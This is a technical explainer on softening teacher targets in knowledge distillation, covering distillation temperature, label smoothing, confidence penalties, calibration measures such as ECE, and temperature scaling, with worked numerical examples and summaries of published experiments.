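# Softening a teacher's targets in knowledge distillation: temperature, label smoothing and confidence penalties

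## Background: what the student is trained on

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The usual purpose is compression, which means training a small student to behave like a large model, or an average of several, that takes too much computation to run for every user. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, and gave the method its name and a standard form that has lasted. *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (Frank and Davis, 2026) compared that form with seven later variants on image classifiers and found that no version consistently beat the rest.

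A student that learns to match its teacher's probabilities can also learn the errors in them. If the teacher assigns 99% probability to answers that are right only 90% of the time, the student is trained towards 99% too. Practitioners respond by softening, which can mean flattening the teacher's distribution with a temperature, mixing in some of the uniform distribution, or penalising the student for confident outputs. Each method changes a different part of the training calculation.

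### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with K classes ends in K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

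Suppose a teacher with four classes (cat, lynx, dog and truck) gives one photograph the logits (5, 3, 1, 0). The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 172.2, so the probabilities are about (0.862, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006). Cat's logit is 2 higher than lynx's, so cat is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as lynx. Lynx is more probable than dog by the same factor.

The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how spread out it is. It runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes are equally likely. The teacher's distribution above has an entropy of 0.474 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) out of a maximum of 1.386.

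Cross-entropy compares a target distribution p with a model's output q: H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log q_k. Its minimum is H(p), the entropy of p, reached only when q equals p. The excess, H(p, q) − H(p), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Hinton and colleagues write the distillation loss as a cross-entropy, and Frank and Davis write it as a KL divergence. The two losses give the student identical gradients because H(p) does not depend on the student.

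### Hard labels and soft targets

A hard label puts all the probability on one class. If the photograph shows a cat, its label is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the cross-entropy reduces to −log q_cat. A soft target, such as the teacher's (0.862, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006), spreads the probability across classes.

The gradient shows what the student gets from each. For cross-entropy after a softmax, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the target's, and training moves the logit the opposite way. Suppose a half-trained student has logits (2, 1, 1, 0) on the same photograph:

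| | Cat | Lynx | Dog | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's probability | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| Gradient from the hard label | −0.466 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| Gradient from the soft target | −0.327 | 0.080 | 0.181 | 0.067 |

Under the hard label, lynx and dog go down by the same amount, while under the soft target, dog goes down more than twice as fast as lynx because the teacher gives lynx a higher probability. This information about which classes are similar is often called dark knowledge. Hinton and colleagues give the example that a classifier has only a small chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

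Their 2015 experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggest how much information such small probabilities can carry. A large, heavily regularised network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller, unregularised one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test 3s, mostly because its bias for that class was far too low. After they raised the bias to a value tuned on the test set, it misclassified 14. This student learned the shape of a 3 entirely from the probability its teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

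### The distillation loss

At ordinary settings those probabilities can be so small that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues mention a 2 to which the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. Their solution is the distillation temperature T: divide all logits by T before the softmax, for teacher and student alike, with T above 1 to flatten the distribution. After training, the student runs at T = 1. Write p(T) and q(T) for the teacher's and student's outputs at temperature T, q for the student's output at T = 1, and y for the hard label. The loss on one example is then

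L = (1 − λ) · H(y, q) + λ · T² · H(p(T), q(T))

The first term is ordinary training on the true label, and the second trains the student to match the teacher's softened outputs. λ sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the true label. The factor T² compensates for the soft term's gradients, which shrink as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the terms.

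Papers write this loss differently. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) and *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (Tang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2020) both state it without T². Frank and Davis drop the true label, which amounts to λ = 1. A value of λ copied from one paper may therefore mean something different in another paper's code.

At T = 1 the two terms merge, because cross-entropy is linear in its target. Training the student on the photograph with λ = 0.9 is the same as training it on the single target (0.876, 0.105, 0.014, 0.005). If the teacher is wrong and the animal is a lynx, the combined target becomes (0.776, 0.205, 0.014, 0.005), and cat is still the largest entry by a wide margin. Lynx would become the largest only if λ were below about 0.57. At the weights people normally use, the true label therefore reduces the effect of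 a confident teacher's mistake but doesn't reverse it, and on unlabelled data the effect isn't reduced at all.

### Confidence, calibration and ECE

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely class, here 0.862. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

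The standard summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here is the calculation for 100 invented predictions that happen to fall into three bins.

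| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.96 | 43 | 0.86 | +0.10 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.08 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.084. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest, but the ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish the two. Deciding whether to soften a teacher requires knowing the direction of the miscalibration as well as its size. Comparing overall confidence (0.824) with overall accuracy (0.76) shows the direction, as does a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin.

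Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) describe two other limitations of ECE in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. Most of a trained network's predictions fall in the highest-confidence bins, which therefore dominate the average, and ECE considers only the predicted class. The second limitation matters a good deal for distillation because the student trains on the whole distribution. A teacher could have a perfect ECE and still give truck a higher probability than lynx when it predicts cat. Classwise ECE partly addresses this by repeating the calculation for every class's probability.

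### Why training on hard labels produces overconfidence

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 typically had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, while a 5-layer LeNet, a much older and less accurate design, had an ECE of 4.9%.

The loss explains much of this. With a hard label, the cross-entropy is positive at any finite setting of the logits. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the paper that proposed label smoothing, observes that training can only approach the minimum by driving the true class's logit ever further above the others. Doubling the running example's logits to (10, 6, 2, 0) keeps the ranking of the classes, but raises the confidence from 0.862 to 0.982 and cuts the loss on a cat from 0.149 to 0.019. If the animal is really a lynx, the same doubling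 raises the loss from 2.15 to 4.02. When a network classifies its whole training set correctly, every training example is like the cat, so scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) splits the logit vector into a length and a direction, and argues more generally that training keeps increasing the length for examples already classified correctly.

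On held-out data, the network gets some images right and others wrong, and overconfidence raises the loss on the ones it gets wrong. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet for 350 passes over CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. After pass 150, when they cut the learning rate, the average test loss rose. The misclassified images accounted for all of the increase, because the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers. The test loss can rise even as accuracy improves. In one of Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, it rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who picks a teacher by accuracy alone will therefore tend to pick an overconfident one.

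*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) found that networks stay close to calibrated on their training set throughout training, and that the gap between test and training ECE is no larger than the gap between test and training error. The paper presents both as empirical regularities with exceptions. In the limit of endless training, a network large enough to fit every example has all its confidences go to 1, and its test ECE equals its test error. A teacher with 90% accuracy would then have an ECE of 0.10. In distillation, the student often trains on the same images as the teacher did. The teacher's outputs on those images are nearly hard labels and nearly always right, so checking its calibration there won't reveal its miscalibration on test images.

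*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that early stopping improves calibration in a simple model, two-class logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many effective parameters as examples. If gradient descent stops at a suitable time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, but if it runs to convergence, the expected loss on new data is infinite and the calibration error never vanishes. The suitable time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical stopping rule. When Mukhoti and colleagues instead chose a stopping point by validation ECE, calibration improved but test error was significantly higher.

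A teacher in use today may well not be overconfident, even though overconfidence is common. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that newer image models are underconfident on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with a thousand classes. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer models' massive pretraining and heavy regularisation may be the reason, although the comparison does not isolate a cause. Softening the outputs of an underconfident teacher would increase its calibration error.

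### Four places to intervene

One expression can hold all the places where a developer can act on the student's confidence. For n training examples, with p̃ᵢ the teacher's output on example i after any alteration,

L = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · [ (1 − λ) · H(yᵢ, qᵢ) + λ · T² · H(p̃ᵢ(T), qᵢ(T)) − β · H(qᵢ) ]

With every wᵢ = 1, β = 0 and p̃ᵢ left as the teacher produced it, this is the standard distillation loss.

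**The teacher's own training** determines its logits before distillation begins. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing, which trains on hard labels mixed with the uniform distribution, cut the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024, but that teachers trained this way produced worse students. Retraining a teacher takes a lot of compute, and is impossible for anyone who has only its outputs. The teacher may also have already been trained with label smoothing, which Frank and Davis use by default when they fine-tune theirs.

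The teacher's outputs are the easiest thing to change. Raising the temperature T or mixing p̃ᵢ with the uniform distribution takes a line of code and doesn't change the teacher itself. However, either method applies the same rule to every example, including those where the teacher's high confidence was justified.

**The student's loss** contains λ and β. A positive β is a confidence penalty, in the form that *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) proposed for ordinary training. It subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the loss, so it penalizes peaked outputs more. The penalty depends only on the student's distribution, so it applies equally whether the student is copying a mistake or a correct answer.

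**Each example's weight**, wᵢ, sets how much that example counts in training without changing its target. A developer can lower the weight where the teacher seems unreliable, or set it to zero to filter the example out.

These places are less separate than they look in the formula. Tang and colleagues show that soft targets already act as weights, because the teacher's confidence in the true class rescales the gradient. In the running example at T = 1 and λ = 1, the gradient on the student's cat logit is 0.327 / 0.466, or about 70%, as large with the soft target as with the hard label. If the teacher had given cat only 0.6, it would have been 14% as large. Softening a target therefore also reduces the weight of its example, and we can't tell from an experiment that changes only the targets which of the two effects helped.

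## Checking whether the teacher is overconfident and whether the student inherits it

A developer can't tell from a teacher's accuracy whether it is overconfident or underconfident. To check, the developer needs labelled examples that the teacher wasn't trained on, preferably a few thousand, and drawn from the same kind of data that the student will be used on.

### Reading a reliability diagram

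On a reliability diagram, a calibrated teacher's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The ECE example has two points below the diagonal, (0.96, 0.86) and (0.78, 0.70), and one above it, (0.55, 0.60).

With only 100 predictions, some of those gaps could be due to chance. In the top bin, which has 50 predictions, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.05, and the gap is twice that. In the lowest bin, which has 20, the standard error is 0.11 and the gap is 0.05. The evidence for overconfidence in the top bin is therefore much stronger than the evidence for underconfidence in the lowest bin.

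In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) split the ECE into two sums, one over the overconfident bins and one over the underconfident bins, to show the direction of the error. In the example, the sums are 0.074 and 0.010. They also use the adaptive calibration error (ACE), which covers every class, as classwise ECE does, and puts the same number of predictions in every bin.

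### Fitting a calibration temperature

The usual correction, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, is temperature scaling. It divides all of the teacher's logits by one number, the calibration temperature, written τ here to keep it apart from the distillation temperature T. The best τ minimises the average cross-entropy on n held-out examples with hard labels:

L(τ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log softmax(zᵢ/τ)_{yᵢ}

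Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best τ, the average logit of the correct class equals the average of Σ p_k z_k, the logit expected under the teacher's own probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives each of 100 held-out photographs the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, in some order. The top class is correct 73 times, the second 19 times, the third 5 times and the fourth 3 times, so the correct class has an average logit of 4.27. The teacher's probabilities at τ = 1 give an expected average of 4.67, which is too high. At τ = 1.5 the expected average is 4.28, and the teacher's confidence in its top class drops from 0.862 to 0.731, close to its accuracy of 0.73.

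A fitted τ above 1 indicates that the teacher is overconfident overall, and a τ below 1 indicates that it is underconfident. Dividing the logits by τ doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

τ is a single number, so it is easy to fit but can't correct every error. Raising it lowers the confidence of every prediction, which in the ECE example would move the upper two bins towards the diagonal and the lowest bin further from it. Changing τ also doesn't change the order of the classes, so a teacher that ranks truck above lynx for an image of a cat will still do so.

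### Why the distillation temperature doesn't do the same job

Calibration and distillation both divide logits by a number, but distillation also divides the student's logits, and does so only during training. If the student matches its teacher perfectly at distillation temperature T, then softmax(s/T) = softmax(z/T), where s are the student's logits and z the teacher's. So s equals z up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the probabilities. At temperature 1, the student is therefore exactly as confident as the unsoftened teacher, whatever T was used in training.

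Dividing the teacher's logits by τ beforehand gives s = z/τ instead, so the student learns the corrected confidence. In the running example, its confidence would be 0.731 rather than 0.862, whether T was 1 or 4. Real students don't match their teachers perfectly, so T can affect their confidence, but it isn't a substitute for calibration.

Kim and colleagues combine the two temperatures in their CIFAR-100 experiments. They apply τ = 1.5 to the teacher and then T = 4 to both networks, which divides the teacher's logits by 6 and the student's by 4.

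### When people disagree about the label

Fitting τ to hard labels assumes that each example has one right answer. Datasets often get that answer by majority vote, which discards any disagreement. If seven of ten annotators see a cat and three see a lynx, the label is cat, and the fit favors pushing the teacher's probability for cat toward 100%.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show the effect in a small simulation with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% choose another. They trained a network on the majority labels and then fitted τ to the same labels. The fit gave τ = 0.62, which made the network more confident. Its ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, so an ordinary reliability diagram would have shown an improvement, but its ECE against labels from randomly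 drawn annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

The same bias appears with real images. Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 images that many people have labelled. For the same type of network, a 50-layer ResNet, they fitted τ = 2.03 to majority labels and τ = 3.18 to the full distribution of votes. When two classes have logits 6 apart, the first temperature gives odds of about 19 to 1 and the second about 7 to 1. A developer using majority labels would correctly conclude that this teacher was overconfident, but would soften its targets too little.

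If the individual votes still exist, the remedy is easy to apply. For each example, one annotator's label is picked at random, and τ is fitted to those labels. The expected cross-entropy over random annotators equals the cross-entropy with the full distribution of votes, and across the paper's four benchmarks this method did as well as using the full distribution. If only majority labels survive, another of the paper's methods builds softer targets from the model's own confidence. It cut the ECE by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, while the best method that used the full distribution cut it by 55% to 87%.

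Votes are not always the right standard for calibration. The share of dermatologists who think a skin lesion is malignant may differ from the probability that it is. A biopsy can settle the question, so a teacher for that task should be calibrated to biopsy results where they are available.

### The case for true class probabilities

There is also a statistical reason to think that calibration makes a better teacher. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, restate a 2021 argument by Menon and colleagues that the ideal target for an input is its true class probabilities, meaning how often each class would be correct among inputs exactly like it.

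Suppose a blurred photograph is a cat with probability 0.7 and a lynx with probability 0.3, and the student currently assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. With a hard label, the loss is 0.511 if the label is cat and 0.916 if it is lynx, which averages 0.632 with a standard deviation of 0.186. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is always 0.632. Both kinds of target therefore have the same average loss and the same best possible student, but hard labels add random variation that a finite dataset may not average out.

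The variation also affects the end of training. If the student reaches (0.7, 0.3), the soft target's gradient is zero. A hard label still pushes the student towards cat on some examples and towards lynx on others. Morad and colleagues analyse what this does to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates a network from a few random examples at a time. Let θ_t be the student's parameters after t steps, θ* the best parameters, α the learning rate and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. For a small enough learning rate, the expected squared distance from the best parameters obeys

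E‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − αμ)^t ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + (2α/μ) · σ

Here σ is the average squared gradient at θ*. The first term shrinks to zero as training continues, but the second keeps the student moving around the optimum. When the targets are the true class probabilities, σ is zero and the second term disappears.

A real teacher only estimates the true probabilities. One of the paper's noise models assumes that the targets are valid distributions and correct on average, with a parameter ε that increases as the noise decreases. In that model, σ is 1/(1 + ε) times its value for hard labels, so a teacher with ε = 5 would leave one sixth of the noise that hard labels produce. Morad and colleagues tested this on 50,000 artificial examples from five overlapping classes, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. The student trained on those probabilities settled at the lowest possible loss. Students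 trained on hard labels or noisy targets stayed above it, and for noisy targets the excess was roughly proportional to 1/(1 + ε).

By the same reasoning, a more accurate teacher can be a worse one. Menon and colleagues bound how far the student's expected loss can exceed the minimum, and the bound depends on the squared distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. Consider two teachers that see two equally common kinds of photograph, each showing either a cat or a lynx:

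| | Probability of cat, first kind | Probability of cat, second kind | Accuracy | Mean squared error in probability of cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.52 | – | 0 |
| Teacher A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 61% | 0.153 |
| Teacher B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 59% | 0.0008 |

Teacher A is more accurate because it always picks the likelier animal. Teacher B picks the less likely animal when two are almost equally likely, but its probabilities are almost exactly right. B is the better teacher according to the theory, and a student that copied it would have a lower expected loss. But a student that perfectly copied A would be more accurate than one that perfectly copied B. The bound concerns the quality of the student's probabilities, so experiments are needed to find out whether its accuracy improves too.

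### Where the premises are weak

The SGD result assumes that the student can represent the true class probabilities. A student much smaller than its teacher often cannot, and then some gradient remains on individual examples even with perfect targets.

The assumption about noise matters more here. Both of the paper's noise models make the teacher's errors average to zero, but an overconfident teacher consistently overestimates the top class's probability. If it always assigns 0.99 where the true probability is 0.7, more data will only bring the student closer to 0.99. Morad and colleagues note that their models leave out bias and correlated errors, so their theorem applies better to a teacher with random errors than to an overconfident one.

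Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good targets. On a balanced ten-class problem, a teacher that gives every class 10% on every image is perfectly calibrated and teaches the student nothing. Let p̂ be the teacher's output, p* the true class probabilities, and c(p̂) the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive the output p̂. The teacher's expected squared error then splits exactly in two:

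E‖p̂ − p*‖² = E‖p̂ − c(p̂)‖² + E‖c(p̂) − p*‖²

The first part is calibration error. The second is the error from treating different inputs alike, which is all of the error for the teacher that always predicts 10%. A calibration temperature can reduce the first part but not the second, because two inputs with the same logits still have the same logits after division by a constant. A developer comparing teachers should therefore check both ECE and held-out cross-entropy after calibration, which is high for an uninformative teacher.

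On images from its own training set, the teacher's outputs are nearly hard and carry the same random variation as the labels. A τ chosen on held-out data softens these outputs, but it can't recover the ambiguity that the teacher lost by memorising the labels.

### Does better calibration make a better teacher?

Kim and colleagues distilled 17 pretrained teachers into each of two small students on CIFAR-100. Better-calibrated teachers tended to have more accurate students. The teachers' ACE accounted for 92% of the variance in accuracy for one student and 90% for the other, while the teachers' accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%. But the teachers also differed in architecture and size, either of which could affect how easily a student learns from them.

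Changing only the calibration is a fairer test. Kim and colleagues divided the teacher's logits by 1.5 and otherwise used standard distillation. Across 11 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy rose in 10, by 0.13 to 2.17 percentage points, and fell by 0.16 in the other. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer ResNet as the teacher, the change raised a MobileNet student's accuracy from 68.6% to 71.6%. The same student reached 68.9% with no teacher, so the uncorrected teacher had made it slightly worse. But these ImageNet runs used T = 1, which left the uncorrected teacher's outputs unsoftened, and an ordinary distillation temperature might have helped as much.

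Some of the paper's results don't fit the calibration explanation well. The divisor of 1.5 was fixed rather than fitted on held-out data, and it softened one teacher's outputs too much. That teacher's overconfident ECE fell from 9.3% to 1.2%, but its ACE, the measure used in the correlations, rose by about 60%. Its student still gained a point of accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher balances the overconfident hard labels in the loss. If so, the best-calibrated teacher isn't always the best one for the student.

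In another comparison, an 18-layer ResNet teacher was more accurate than a narrower but deeper residual network (77.4% against 75.5%) but produced a worse student (74.4% against 75.4%). The theory allows for this. Temperature scaling, which divided the 18-layer ResNet's logits by 1.5, raised the students' accuracy to 74.7% and 76.1% but widened the gap between them. It therefore didn't remove whatever made the more accurate network a worse teacher.

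Morad and colleagues changed the teacher itself, using a Bayesian neural network. Such a network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and it predicts by averaging over several random draws of the weights. When the draws disagree, the average is less confident. They compared these teachers with ordinary ones on CIFAR-100, running each of 12 teacher–student pairs five times under six settings of λ and the temperatures.

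Without softening, replacing an ordinary 50-layer ResNet with a Bayesian version raised one student's accuracy by 3.18 points, although the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate. When each teacher had its best setting, the gain for that pair was 2.03 points. The largest gain for any pair was 4.27 points, again with a teacher 0.26 points more accurate. A second method, the Laplace approximation, makes an already trained teacher Bayesian, here only in its last layer. Its results show even more clearly that a teacher can teach better without being more accurate. It made the same ResNet 0.58 points less accurate, but without softening it raised one student's accuracy from 67.7% to 72.5%.

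Ordinary softening can supply much of this benefit. For one pair, the ordinary teacher's student scored 73.5% at T = 1 and 76.3% at T = 4, while the Bayesian teacher's student scored 76.2% without softening and 77.3% at its best setting. The Bayesian advantage therefore shrank to about one point once both teachers had a suitable temperature. The paper attributes this remaining gap to better calibration, but it did not measure calibration and reports no ECE for any of its teachers.

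One of its results does support the theory's account of random noise. A Bayesian teacher that uses a single draw of its weights is much less accurate than one that averages several. In one teacher-student pair, going from one draw to seven raised the teacher's accuracy by about 5.5 points and the student's by only 0.4. The student sees each image many times, with a fresh draw of the teacher's weights each time, so training already averages over the draws.

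The study also tested two earlier methods that train a teacher to better estimate true class probabilities. One raised or lowered student accuracy by less than half a point. The other, which replaces cross-entropy with squared error, reduced it by 0.9 to 3.5 points in the six pairs where teacher and student had related architectures. The study did not run either method with all of its original training settings, which may have hurt the results.

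In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used BERT, a 2018 language model, as the teacher and fine-tuned it to sort short texts into 4 to 150 categories. They changed the training loss to reward the teacher for spreading out its probability on examples it has trouble classifying. Wherever the teacher's top class was wrong, they also moved probability from that class to the true one, up to half of the wrong class's probability or 0.7 times its lead, whichever was smaller.

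Together the changes raised the average accuracy of a four-layer student from 88.2% to 92.5%. The new loss alone gave 92.2%, even though it left the teacher slightly less accurate than normal fine-tuning did. The gains were 5 to 10 points on the three datasets with 60 or more categories, but on news articles with four categories the student got slightly worse. With few classes, the teacher's outputs contain little information about which wrong answers are similar.

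Not all of this gain comes from calibration. If the running example's photograph shows a lynx, the second change moves 0.431 of probability from cat to lynx, which makes lynx the top class at 0.548. This change uses the true label to correct the teacher's answer, and on its own it raised the student's average to 91.7%. The calibration results that *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* emphasises are also hard to interpret, because they give the ECE on wrong predictions only. Accuracy on wrong predictions is zero by definition, so this ECE equals the student's average confidence when it is wrong, and a student that was underconfident on every input would score well.

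### Does the student inherit the overconfidence?

The perfect-match calculation predicts that an overconfident teacher will produce an overconfident student. Kim and colleagues (2025) measured both sides for two CIFAR-100 pairs, with and without the divisor of 1.5:

| Pair | Teacher's logits | Teacher's overconfident ECE | Student's overconfident ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet to a smaller Wide ResNet | Unchanged | 11.2% | 11.1% |
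| Wide ResNet to a smaller Wide ResNet | Divided by 1.5 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| ResNet to ShuffleNet | Unchanged | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| ResNet to ShuffleNet | Divided by 1.5 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

In the first pair, the student is about as overconfident as its teacher. In the second, the student is more overconfident than its teacher, even after the correction. This student is a ShuffleNet, a small network with a different design from its teacher's, and it made more mistakes. If a student copies a teacher's confidence but not all of its accuracy, it ends up more overconfident, so checking the teacher isn't enough to show whether the student is overconfident.

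*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) reports that calibration passes from teacher to student independently of accuracy, in experiments where the student trained on images blended in pairs.

An overconfident student is also easy to correct after training by fitting a calibration temperature to it. If well-calibrated confidence is the only goal, this is simpler than changing the teacher. Calibrating the teacher is worthwhile mainly when it also makes the student more accurate.

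In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, as the teacher on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer choices. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but it answered only 44.7% of the problems correctly. A student with 86 million parameters, trained on the teacher's output probabilities and the true labels, had an average confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it was at least about 30% for the teacher and 21% for the student.

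The same student reached 29.3% when it trained on the hard labels alone, so in this case the teacher's probabilities made it less accurate. Fine-tuning the teacher raised its accuracy to 52.3% but improved its student's only slightly, to 27.8%.

Brown and Russell got better results by bypassing the teacher's output layer. They trained a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations and predicts the answer. The probe was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate. The student trained on its predictions was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. This reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 points to 6, but the student was barely more accurate than one trained on hard labels. The probe was both more accurate and better calibrated than the teacher's own output, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of calibration. The paper doesn't include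 a student trained on the original outputs after temperature scaling, which would have helped separate them by lowering the teacher's confidence without changing its answers.

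## Setting the temperature

The distillation temperature T affects which parts of the teacher's logits the student matches best, because real students match the teacher imperfectly. A perfect match would give the student the teacher's logits at any T. In published experiments on image classifiers, the choice of T has changed the student's accuracy by amounts ranging from a few tenths of a percentage point to more than three points.

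### What T does to the targets

For any two classes j and k, the softmax formula gives

log(p_j(T) / p_k(T)) = (z_j − z_k) / T = (1/T) · log(p_j / p_k)

So T divides every log-ratio between classes by the same number and keeps their order. With the running example's logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the targets are:

| T | Cat | Lynx | Dog | Truck | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.474 |
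| 2 | 0.631 | 0.232 | 0.085 | 0.052 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.442 | 0.268 | 0.163 | 0.127 | 1.271 |
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.217 | 0.196 | 1.367 |
| 40 | 0.267 | 0.254 | 0.242 | 0.236 | 1.385 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 4 reduces the ratio of cat's probability to lynx's from 7.4 to 1.65, and the ratio of cat's to truck's from 148 to 3.5. By T = 40, the entropy is almost at its maximum of 1.386.

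Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, write temperature scaling as a power, with p_k(T) proportional to p_k raised to 1/T. A developer who has a teacher's full output probabilities but not its logits can therefore apply any temperature.

The effect of T depends on the scale of the teacher's logits. Logits of (10, 6, 2, 0) at T = 8 give the same targets as (5, 3, 1, 0) at T = 4. Label smoothing, weight decay and training length all change the scale of a teacher's logits, so a temperature that worked for one teacher may be far too high or too low for another.

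### The gradient and its high-temperature limit

Let s be the student's logits. The softmax and cross-entropy together contribute the difference between the two distributions, and dividing s by T contributes a factor of 1/T, so the gradient of the soft term on the student's logit for class k is

∂H(p(T), q(T)) / ∂s_k = (1/T) · (q_k(T) − p_k(T))

When T is large compared with the logits, exp(s_k/T) is close to 1 + s_k/T. With K classes and a mean logit s̄, the student's probability is then about 1/K + (s_k − s̄)/(KT), and the teacher's has the same form. Subtracting one from the other gives

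∂H / ∂s_k ≈ (1 / KT²) · [(s_k − s̄) − (z_k − z̄)]

The soft term's gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T². One factor of 1/T comes from dividing the student's logits by T, and the other from the teacher's and student's distributions moving closer together as both flatten. Multiplying the soft term by T² cancels both factors. Without this correction, raising T from 4 to 20 would cut the gradient by a factor of about 25.

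After the correction, the gradient is that of a squared error between centred logits (logits with their average subtracted). Hinton and colleagues derived this limit for logits that already average zero. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) removed that assumption after finding that the student's average logit drifts away from zero as T rises. The drift doesn't affect the student's predictions.

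For the half-trained student with logits (2, 1, 1, 0), the gradients after multiplication by T² are:

| T | Cat | Lynx | Dog | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.327 | 0.080 | 0.181 | 0.067 |
| 4 | −0.505 | −0.089 | 0.334 | 0.260 |
| 10 | −0.474 | −0.151 | 0.328 | 0.297 |
| Limit | −0.438 | −0.188 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

At T = 1, training lowers the student's lynx logit, because the student gives lynx a probability of 0.197 and the teacher gives it only 0.117. At T = 4, training raises it. The teacher's lynx logit is 0.75 above the teacher's average logit, while the student's is exactly at the student's average, and at higher temperatures this difference matters more than the difference between the probabilities at T = 1. The gradient for truck is small at T = 1 because both models already give truck a low probability, but in the high-temperature limit it is as large as the gradient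 for dog.

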